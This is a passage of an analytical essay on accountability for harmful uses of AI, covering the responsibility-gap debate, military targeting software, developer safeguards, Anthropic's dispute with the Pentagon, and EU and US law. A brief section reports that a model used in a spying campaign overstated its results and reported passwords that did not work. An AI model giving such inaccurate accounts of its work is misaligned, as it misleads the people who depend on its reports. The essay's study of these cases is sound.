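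Doctors have sometimes gained little from good AI advice. In a randomised study cited in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. A later trial found a modest improvement. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. The pattern may be similar in welfare offices. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when its answers were accurate.

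### The argument that nobody is responsible

People check a machine more carefully if they expect to answer for the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, the task and the design of the screen. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer automation bias errors when they had to account for their accuracy or overall performance. But some philosophers have argued that we could not fairly hold anyone to account for what certain machines do.

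Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that it is fair to blame people for what a machine does only if they could know how it would behave and could control it. Some machines keep learning in use, so their behaviour comes to depend on what they encounter. The manufacturer then can't predict it and the operator can't control it, so he concluded that blaming either would be unfair, even though someone has been harmed.

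Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and asked who would be guilty of the war crime. The programmer may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, and couldn't foresee the choices of a machine that learns. The commander sent the weapon out but didn't choose this target, and the more freely the weapon chooses, the less fair it is to blame him. The machine did choose, but punishing it would be pointless because it can't suffer. So nobody can properly be held responsible. Sparrow holds that a just war requires somebody who can answer for each death, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

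The argument can also apply to a face match or a target list, even though a person approves the result. A reviewer with no time and no independent information has little more control over the outcome than Sparrow's commander. Poor review could therefore create the same gap in responsibility, and the reviewer's approval would hide it.

### Replies to Matthias and Sparrow

The commander's excuse is the weakest step. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich objects that this excuse wrongly assumes commanders have no control over whether the weapon does harm. A commander can keep the weapon on the ground or send it somewhere without civilians. If he knows that it sometimes attacks the wrong people and launches it near a town anyway, he can be held responsible for taking that risk, even though he didn't choose the victim. We already judge a man this way if he lets a dog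 he knows is dangerous loose in a playground.

This reply depends on what the commander knew. If the manufacturer hid bad test results, much of the blame moves to the manufacturer, but it doesn't disappear. The commander also deserves blame for recklessness rather than deliberate murder, which may seem too little to the victims' families.

Institutions can also be held responsible. Detroit paid Robert Williams, and the Dutch state is compensating tens of thousands of parents, without anyone first having to identify a guilty official. Compensation is harder to get in war, because a state generally owes nothing for an accident that breaks no international rule. Crootof has long argued for ways to compensate civilians harmed in wartime accidents, partly to give armies a reason to avoid them. The obvious objection is that taxpayers pay while the people who made the decisions keep their jobs.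 Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can itself deserve blame, since it can weigh reasons and act on them, but even then somebody has to make it change.

John Danaher, by contrast, thinks it may sometimes be good to let a machine decide and to accept that nobody is to blame. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he argues that some decisions are terrible whichever option is chosen, such as which of two patients gets the last ventilator, and that blaming the person who has to choose can be cruel. That is plausible for ventilators, but few of the disputed uses of AI involve such a choice. The police could have checked where Williams was on the day of the theft, and American planners could have looked at an up-to-date picture of the school in Minab.

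### Blame for the nearest person

Often somebody is blamed, but it may be the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly a plane that normally flew itself. Much of the public criticism was about their mistakes.

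Green sees the same pattern in Detroit. After Williams's arrest, the companies behind the software blamed the way police had used it. The police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed a "horrible investigation". The force disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they had introduced a system with known weaknesses on Black faces in a largely Black city.

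The detective, however, could have looked for other evidence before the line-up. Elish's idea fits better when the reviewer could not have done the job well, like a passport officer given 18 seconds and eight similar faces. A manager who sets that pace is responsible for many of the resulting errors.

### Meaningful human control over one approval

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define real control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions, which apply to the people and the organisation as well as the software.

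The *tracking* condition requires the whole system to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons that should guide it. If the reason for an attack disappears, the attack should not happen. The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects.

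An Israeli officer described approving a name from Lavender in 20 seconds, mainly by checking that the target was male. If the man were a civil defence worker, that would be a decisive reason not to kill him, but the officer would still approve the name. The approval fails the tracking condition because it depends on the target's sex but not on whether he is innocent.

More time alone wouldn't solve this, because the officer would also have to look at the intelligence behind the name. A soldier may need only two seconds to see that a man has raised his hands, because what he needs to know is in front of him.

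Tracing is more complicated, because the officer may not understand how the software picked the name, in which case he can't meet the condition himself. But whoever let the staff adopt the list, knowing that about one name in ten was wrong, understood the risk well enough to answer for it. If the officers' account is right, the army lacked meaningful control over the individual killings, but responsibility for them can still be traced to people above the officer at the screen.

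Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. They cite a later *Washington Post* investigation and write that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence the army's commanders required under its rules of engagement. If so, an officer may have looked more carefully than the early reports suggest, but commanders still chose how much doubt to accept.

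### A gap or a refusal

None of the best-documented cases involves a machine that surprised everyone by learning something new. Dutch officials knew that their model used citizenship because they had included it. Prosecutors still decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation into the tax office. At Minab, people had reportedly ignored warnings about old intelligence, and the Pentagon still hasn't published its findings. People could have answered for the results in these cases, but the institutions with the power to make them do so mostly declined.

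Such people could be held responsible under the law. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo explains that a gross failure to check a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness. Planners also choose the data such a platform uses, and she argues that giving it outdated records would be a preventable human failure and a breach of the duty to take precautions.

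Blame is harder to assign when many people each contribute a little, as at Minab, and perhaps none of them deserves a heavy punishment. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. This is a good reason to hold the organisation and its leaders responsible, because they divided up the work.

A true gap in responsibility is most likely when a weapon that searches for its own targets does something that neither its makers nor its commander could reasonably have expected. Ordinary weapons cause such accidents too. But outsiders can wrongly conclude that nobody was responsible when the evidence is simply missing. Bo warns that hard-to-inspect systems could seriously hamper an investigation, and points to ways of recording how each decision was made. An army that could have recorded what the software recommended, what the officer saw and how long he looked,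 but chose not to, can at least be held responsible for that choice.

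## Limits set by developers and suppliers

Courts and investigators usually examine an AI system after it has hurt someone. A company that builds or hosts the system can sometimes act sooner, by turning a customer away, training the software to refuse certain requests or cutting off the service.

### What a company can do, and when

| Measure | When it takes effect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
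| Usage policy | When the customer accepts the rules | Customers who ignore them |
| Checking who the customer is | Before the customer gets access | What a respectable-looking customer intends to do |
| Training the model to refuse | At each request | Harmful purposes behind ordinary requests |
| Monitoring for abuse | During use or afterwards | Anything on computers the company can't see |
| Closing accounts | After the company finds abuse | Harm already done, and the user's next supplier |
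| Contract terms | At signing, and when one side enforces them | Breaches the customer keeps quiet about |

Refusals trained into a model work even where nobody from the developer is watching. But the model has little information besides the request, and a request to summarise a firm's accounts looks the same whether it comes from an auditor or a blackmailer deciding how much to demand. The developer must also be willing to impose refusals. xAI restricted Grok's pictures of undressed people only after the chatbot had made huge numbers of them.

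Monitoring can produce far more false alerts than correct ones when serious crimes are rare, which is known as the base-rate problem. Suppose a developer handles 100 million conversations a day, and 1,000 of them are part of a serious crime. A monitor that flags 90% of those, and one in a thousand of the others, produces 900 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones. Waiting for several alerts from the same account works much better. If false alerts were random, an innocent user with 20 conversations would have about one chance in a million of setting off three or more, while a criminal with 20 criminal conversations would almost certainly do so. In practice, false alerts may cluster in one account, such as a security researcher's, so a person still has to review them. Waiting for more evidence also gives the criminal more time.

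Monitoring is itself a form of surveillance, because software has to read every customer's conversations to find a few criminals. People who tell a chatbot about their illnesses or marriages have good reason to care who else can read what they wrote.

A developer sees far less once its model runs on a government's own systems. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers. Its monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't stop anything. Anthropic also can't read the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model after installation. Judge Rita Lin therefore called the usage policy for this work "a purely contractual limit".

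Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer doesn't know who all the users are. Meta's rules for its Llama models banned military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military intelligence tool on one of them. Meta correctly called this unauthorised, but the researchers already had the model. A few days later Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors.

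### Extortion and espionage with Claude

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and blackmail them. The victims included health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped the criminal get into their networks and choose which files to take. It also studied the victims' finances to work out what they might pay, and wrote the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

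Anthropic closed the accounts, built a detector for this kind of activity and passed technical details to the authorities. These steps may have protected later victims, but the criminal still had the stolen files.

In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The spies had used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude also overstated its results, sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work, so the spies had to check its output.

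Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out its extent, closing accounts and notifying affected organisations. The warnings probably helped more than the closures, because a victim who knows about a break-in can shut the intruder out, whichever model the intruder uses next. Some security researchers complained that the company hadn't published the technical traces that would let others check its claims, so outsiders can't easily assess the attribution to China. The claim that Claude took part is stronger, since Anthropic had the logs and had little to gain from admitting that its safeguards had failed.

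OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since it began publishing threat reports in February 2024. It found that most had used AI to speed up familiar methods rather than to do anything new.

The two companies' 2026 reports describe influence campaigns that a developer could only partly disrupt. Anthropic could cut off the Malaysian platform, but only X could remove the platform's fake accounts. Chinese police seem to have used ChatGPT for only a small part of their work. A developer can withdraw its own model, which is sometimes the best one available, but it seldom learns what the banned user does afterwards.

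### Microsoft and the Palestinian phone calls

Microsoft learned from journalists how Unit 8200, an important customer in Israeli intelligence, was using its cloud service, Azure. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the unit, which was training a language model on intercepted conversations, had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure since 2022. The archive held millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank, and much of it was in a data centre in the Netherlands. People in the unit said officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes and find grounds for arrests.

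Three months earlier, Microsoft had said that a review found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but that it couldn't see how customers use its software on their own servers. After the newspaper reports, it ordered a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services, citing its rule against mass surveillance of civilians.

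The reviewers examined Microsoft's business records but not the customer's files. Microsoft therefore confirmed that the customer had used its storage and AI services, but not what was on the recordings or whether they had led to any air strike.

By then the unit had reportedly moved the archive out of the Netherlands. The *Guardian*'s sources said that it did so within days of the August report and planned to put the archive on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's decision ended its own part in the project, which probably continued without it.

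A customer can also use a contract to prevent a supplier from withdrawing. In October 2025 the same three outlets reported that Nimbus, Israel's 2021 cloud agreement with Google and Amazon, forbids the companies from restricting how the government uses their products, even when that use breaks their normal terms of service. Israeli officials had reportedly feared that employees or shareholders would press the companies to pull out. Google has said that government ministries using its cloud under the agreement must follow its terms and usage policy. Without the full contract, outsiders can't tell which account is right.

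### Google and Project Maven

Israel had a precedent to worry about in Google's work on Project Maven. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against the company's drone-video work for the project. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote. About a dozen resigned. That June the company told staff it wouldn't renew the contract when it ran out the next year. It also published a set of principles, including a pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

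Palantir took over the programme after Google left. Leaving still kept Google's engineers out of that work, as they had asked, and the pledge lasted more than six years.

In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to support national security. The new principles call for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. A company can change a voluntary promise whenever it likes, and the people it protected have no say.

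### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic, unlike Google, wanted to work with the military. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Klare writes that it became part of the Maven system late that year. The company's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. But they banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted these terms for some time, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

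That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

The two sides also disagreed about what the limits would mean in practice. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. He described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy. But if the Pentagon had to call Anthropic during an attack, it would depend on the company's answer, even if Anthropic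 meant the call as a concession.

The distrust grew further when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the question made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude.

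On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if the company refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He formally designated it a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that the government had never applied this label to an American company.

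The war on Iran began the day after Trump's order, while Claude was still running inside Maven. Neither of Anthropic's limits appears to have ruled out this use, because people approved the attacks and the ban on mass surveillance protected only Americans.

Other companies were willing to supply the Pentagon. Lawfare reports that xAI quickly agreed to provide Grok without restrictions. OpenAI announced a deal for classified work and said that it, too, ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. But in the contract language it published, the weapons limit applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Department's policy, Directive 3000.09, doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. The surveillance clause forbids only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, so it could still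 allow monitoring with a few constraints.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for the company in San Francisco. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She found that Anthropic didn't fit the law's definition, that the government had denied it a fair hearing, and that officials had punished it for criticising them.

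She relied largely on the government's own conduct. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security, then called it a danger a few days later. On 4 March, the day after the formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that "we are very close here". The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

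The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 law at issue is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that its motives didn't matter. The company trains restrictions into Claude, and these had sometimes stopped the model from doing what government users asked. This happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, because the agency was using the commercial version.

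The judges disagreed about how much control Anthropic had over its models. It couldn't access a model once it was installed. Katsas answered that the Pentagon would need new versions, and Anthropic would shape how each one behaved. That is true, but according to Lin's ruling, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before approving it. Testing can't rule out unexpected behavior in battle, whether the model comes from Anthropic or a rival.

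The courts disagreed on free speech. In a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas pointed out that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's views for two years and acted only when the contract talks failed. That explains well why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but much less well why Hegseth forbade every military contractor to do any business with the company, an order that only Lin had to judge.

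Her ruling blocked that order and Trump's government-wide ban (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The designation under the 2018 law still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The outcome may matter little for the Pentagon's own work, because about 90% of the classified work had already moved to other suppliers by September (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

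### Who should decide

The case for the government rests on accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain one, but nobody elected Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but can't become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". AFPI, the America First Policy Institute, was the only group to file a brief supporting the government in the appeal. A supplier could also misuse a veto. If it disliked a war, or had a factory in the enemy's country, it might withhold its software when soldiers needed it most.

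This objection is strong against a supplier that can disable a system after selling it. In June Trump required suppliers to get the government's approval before they disable, degrade or modify a model that the armed forces depend on. That rule is reasonable even for people who share Anthropic's worries, because a company with a secret way to disable an army's systems would hold the kind of unchecked power that Pettit calls domination. The objection is much weaker against a company that states its limits before the sale. The Pentagon could read Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, and Lin noted that both sides accepted the Pentagon's right to do so. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers.

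Trained refusals fall somewhere between the two, because they may stop a model during a task the contract doesn't mention. In a fair arrangement, the supplier would disclose these refusals as fully as it can and let the customer test for any others.

Companies can also know things that governments don't. Anthropic had tested Claude and judged it too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and an engineer who thinks a bridge will collapse shouldn't certify it even if the client is an elected government. Anthropic's objection to surveillance, however, was mostly moral. Amodei pointed out in February that American agencies may legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. A model could combine those records into a file on almost everyone, so a promise to stay within the law would do little to protect Americans from this kind of surveillance.

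Congress should change the law, because companies' voluntary limits are a poor substitute. Google dropped its pledge in a blog post, and Anthropic's limit on surveillance covered only Americans. But the need for better laws doesn't oblige a company to help with uses it opposes in the meantime. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, contends that Anthropic would have had to create new models to do what it opposed, and that the Constitution protects it from being forced to. Whether or not courts accept that, we generally let people refuse work they think is wrong, as long as others are free to take it.

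Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the appeal, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". If the threat works, the Pentagon will hear fewer objections from the people who know the software's faults. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may already be becoming more careful about airing disputes.

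A single company's refusal can slow a use of AI and make it more public, but can't prevent it if competitors will support it. Refusal has more effect if skilled staff elsewhere agree with it. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeal, in their personal capacities. In 2018 Google's staff made the company give up a contract, but this time OpenAI kept its deal.

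## What the law reached and what it missed

A company can't repeal a statute the way Google dropped its pledge on weapons. But a statute works only if it covers the operator, somebody can discover a breach, and a penalty follows. Some law applied to most of the best-known harmful uses of AI, but often nobody could discover the breach or no penalty followed.

### What the European Union bans

Article 5 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) forbids certain uses of AI. Its first eight bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to fine violators since 2 August 2025.

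| What Article 5 forbids | What narrows the ban |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | It must noticeably impair their ability to decide, and cause or be likely to cause significant harm |
| Exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation | It must distort people's behaviour, with the same test of significant harm |
| Scoring people on their behaviour or personal traits over time | The score must lead to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment |
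| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | The prediction must rest solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Scraping faces from the internet or security cameras to build a database | The scraping must be untargeted |
| Reading emotions at work or in education | The software must use biometric data, such as a face or voice; medical and safety uses are allowed |
| Sorting individuals by biometric data to deduce race, politics, religion, union membership or sexuality | Labelling lawfully acquired data is allowed, including for police work |
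| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Three purposes are allowed, with approval from a judge or independent authority |

The ban on manipulation would probably miss most of the covert persuasion on record. It took effect while the Zurich researchers were still posting on Reddit, but a changed opinion about a forum topic is hardly significant harm, and the Act exempts some systems built purely for research. A company whose companion app makes a lonely user feel guilty for logging off can also argue that the harm is insignificant if the user stays only ten more minutes. The ban applies even if the company didn't intend to distort behaviour, but somebody has to prove the harm, and small harms to millions of people are difficult to prove one by one.

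The word "solely" weakens the Act's ban on predicting crime based solely on a person's profile. A police force may be able to avoid the ban by also giving the software other information, such as reports of where the person has been. The Act also allows software that supports a human assessment already based on facts linked to a crime. That exception is sensible because detectives have to be able to follow evidence.

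The Dutch childcare model might have broken the ban on social scoring, because it raised people's scores for not being citizens and the consequences were disproportionate. But the tax office could have argued that it was only checking claims for childcare benefit. The Act classes most welfare scoring as high-risk instead of banning it, and requires tests, records and human oversight. Those requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but legislators postponed them to December 2027.

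About a year after the first bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement. It also described responsibility as split among many national bodies. Some companies may have quietly withdrawn banned products, a success that enforcement records wouldn't show. But people can't complain about breaches they don't know about, and an employee can't easily tell that software is inferring her mood from her voice.

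The scope of the law's bans is also open to argument. The European Commission published guidelines on them in February 2025, but the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding and that each case needs its own assessment.

### Live cameras and the Budapest march

Under the Act, police may use live facial recognition to look for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people. They may also use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law has to permit the use, and police need approval in advance. In an emergency, they can start without approval but have to request it within 24 hours.

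London's watchlists would probably be too broad for these rules, but Britain has left the European Union. The ban also doesn't cover searches of recorded images, which the Moscow police apparently used to identify Nikolay Glukhin.

Hungary soon tested the distinction between live and recorded images. In March 2025 its parliament made it an offence to attend an assembly such as Budapest Pride, and allowed police to identify participants with facial recognition. The maximum fine was 200,000 forints (about €500), so the offence was far too minor for Article 5's exception. Civil-liberties lawyers argued that the plan was illegal. But police sent still images to a government institute for matching, so the state could argue that the search wasn't live. The question was still unsettled when a huge crowd marched that June. The police said afterwards that they wouldn't pursue the participants.

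It makes little difference to a marcher whether the match takes two seconds or two days. The ban is worded to stop police from finding someone in a crowd on the spot, so it is poorly suited to stopping a government that wants the names of everyone who marched.

### The new ban on undressing apps

Grok's pictures of undressed women led the Union to add two more bans. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that neither was in the Commission's original proposal of November 2025. National governments added them to their negotiating position in March 2026, and the European Parliament added a similar ban at the same time. The two bans took effect on 2 December, less than a year after the pictures flooded X, which is very fast for European legislation.

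The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, forbids AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also forbids AI systems that make child sexual abuse material. A developer breaks these rules if the system is meant to produce such material, or if such output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks them only by setting out to make such material.

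The rule on safeguards seems written with Grok in mind, but the regulation's introduction excludes partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity. Many of the Grok pictures showed women in bikinis, so the ban wouldn't cover them, even though they caused the scandal that led to it. Michael McNamara, one of the parliament's negotiators, overstated what the measure covers when he called it "an outright ban" in the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

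A schoolboy who uses AI to make a fake nude from a classmate's photo is also outside the ban, because the Act doesn't treat private individuals as deployers. His case falls under ordinary criminal law. A separate EU directive requires member states to make publishing harmful sexual fakes without consent a crime by June 2027, but it doesn't require them to criminalize making one and keeping it private.

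The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). An undressing site that takes in €1 million a year would therefore be fined at most €70,000, and regulators couldn't collect even that if they couldn't find its owners.

Jarovsky adds that older generators must now mark their output in a machine-readable form, as new ones already had to. The details of the undressing ban are not yet settled. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

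### Armies and intelligence services

None of these bans applies to a system used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the operator is an army or a private contractor. The Act would not cover a system like Lavender if a European army built one.

The Union had legal reasons for this, since its treaties leave national security to the member states. The Act's introduction also treats international law as the better framework for lethal force. That law binds armies, as the United Nations mission's findings on Minab show, but it has no regulator who can inspect a targeting system before a war.

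The exclusion can also matter at home. According to the introductory text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm, a system sold for civilian or police work falls outside the Act when used for national security. The police could therefore need a judge's approval to use cameras and software that the intelligence service could use outside the Act. National laws and the European Convention on Human Rights still limit the intelligence service, but a government that calls its critics a threat to national security has an incentive to classify surveillance of them as national security work.

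### Clearview's unpaid fines

In the Clearview case, regulators had a law to apply, knew about the breach and imposed penalties, but couldn't collect them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts the use of people's biometric data. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 for collecting images of Europeans' faces, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. A further French penalty for noncompliance brought the total to nearly €100 million.

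By April 2025, Clearview hadn't paid any of its EU fines, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), a joint investigation by Greek and Italian journalists. The company has no known offices or assets in the EU, and no treaty requires American courts to collect such fines. Greece tried to serve its decision through its consulate in New York, but nobody from the company came to receive it. "We don't expect to get the payment," said a Greek official, who described the strategy as naming and shaming.

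Clearview says European law doesn't apply to it because it has no office or customers in the Union. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, also said the company can't delete pictures of French residents because a photograph doesn't show where someone lives or what passport they hold. That is a strange defence, since the company sells a tool for identifying people. The Act's newer ban on scraping faces may be just as hard to enforce, because a regulator that can't collect a privacy fine won't find a larger fine easier to collect.

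Britain is the only European country where Clearview has fought in court. A tribunal threw out the regulator's case in 2023 for lack of jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal partly reversed that decision in October 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's appeal a year later. Clearview argues that its technology doesn't monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). If Clearview is right about the deletion order, the order threatens the company far more than the £7.5m fine does.

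Regulators can also put pressure on people within their reach. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could face heavy penalties for using Clearview, and it has investigated whether the company's directors are personally liable. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. If convicted, the managers could be jailed, particularly if they travelled to Europe.

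An Illinois law achieved more against Clearview than the European fines did, because the company could not ignore an American court. The law lets people sue companies that collect their biometric data without consent. In 2022 Clearview settled one such case by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. In 2025 a judge approved a second settlement, which gave the people affected a 23% stake in the company. The stake was then worth about $52 million. This is an odd remedy, because people who object to Clearview's business now benefit if it grows. Crow's Nest reports that in November 2026 a judge allowed a class action under the same law to proceed against Amazon.

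Even companies with large European offices can delay payment for years, because a fine isn't due until the courts confirm it. Ireland's regulator has fined companies about €4.5 billion in total but has collected barely €20 million, less than half of one per cent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

### The United States

The United States has no general federal statute on AI or on privacy, and none on police use of facial recognition. Congress has passed a narrower law, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. In April 2026 James Strahler, an Ohio man who had made sexual fakes of women he knew, became the first person convicted under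 the act.

Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the rule, sent warning letters to a dozen websites that month. Platforms must remove copies as well, according to the commission's guidance, reprinted in Hays Post's *Was your intimate image shared online without your consent?* (2026). Victims can report a site that misses the deadline.

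The federal law punishes people who publish a fake and platforms that leave it up, but it doesn't ban the software. Minnesota tried to ban it, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the state's law. Mike Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt, despises undressing apps but thinks xAI has a good case and that the law is so broad it violates the right to free speech. The European version avoids some of this problem by covering only realistic pictures of identifiable people and by giving developers a legal defense if they use reasonable safeguards.

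A removal rule can also be abused. A platform with 48 hours to decide and a penalty only for leaving pictures up will tend to delete whatever people complain about. Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use the law for himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online. The law covers only intimate images, so he couldn't properly use it against ordinary criticism. But it gives the person who posted a picture no formal way to contest a false complaint.

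American limits on police surveillance are mostly local. In 2019, San Francisco became the first major city to ban its police from using facial recognition. The *Washington Post* later uncovered police practices that cities' own oversight had missed. It reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin had got around their cities' bans by asking other forces to run searches for them. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private network of facial recognition cameras for two years, although a city ordinance restricted such searches.

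A city can protect itself better by not collecting the data. Menomonie, Wisconsin, voted in November 2026 to remove Flock's number-plate cameras from its budget. Without the cameras, the city collects no plate data for a sheriff in Texas to search. Federal officers can still bring their own equipment, however. Crow's Nest lists reports from the same month that ICE was scanning cars at random, contrary to its parent department's privacy rules.

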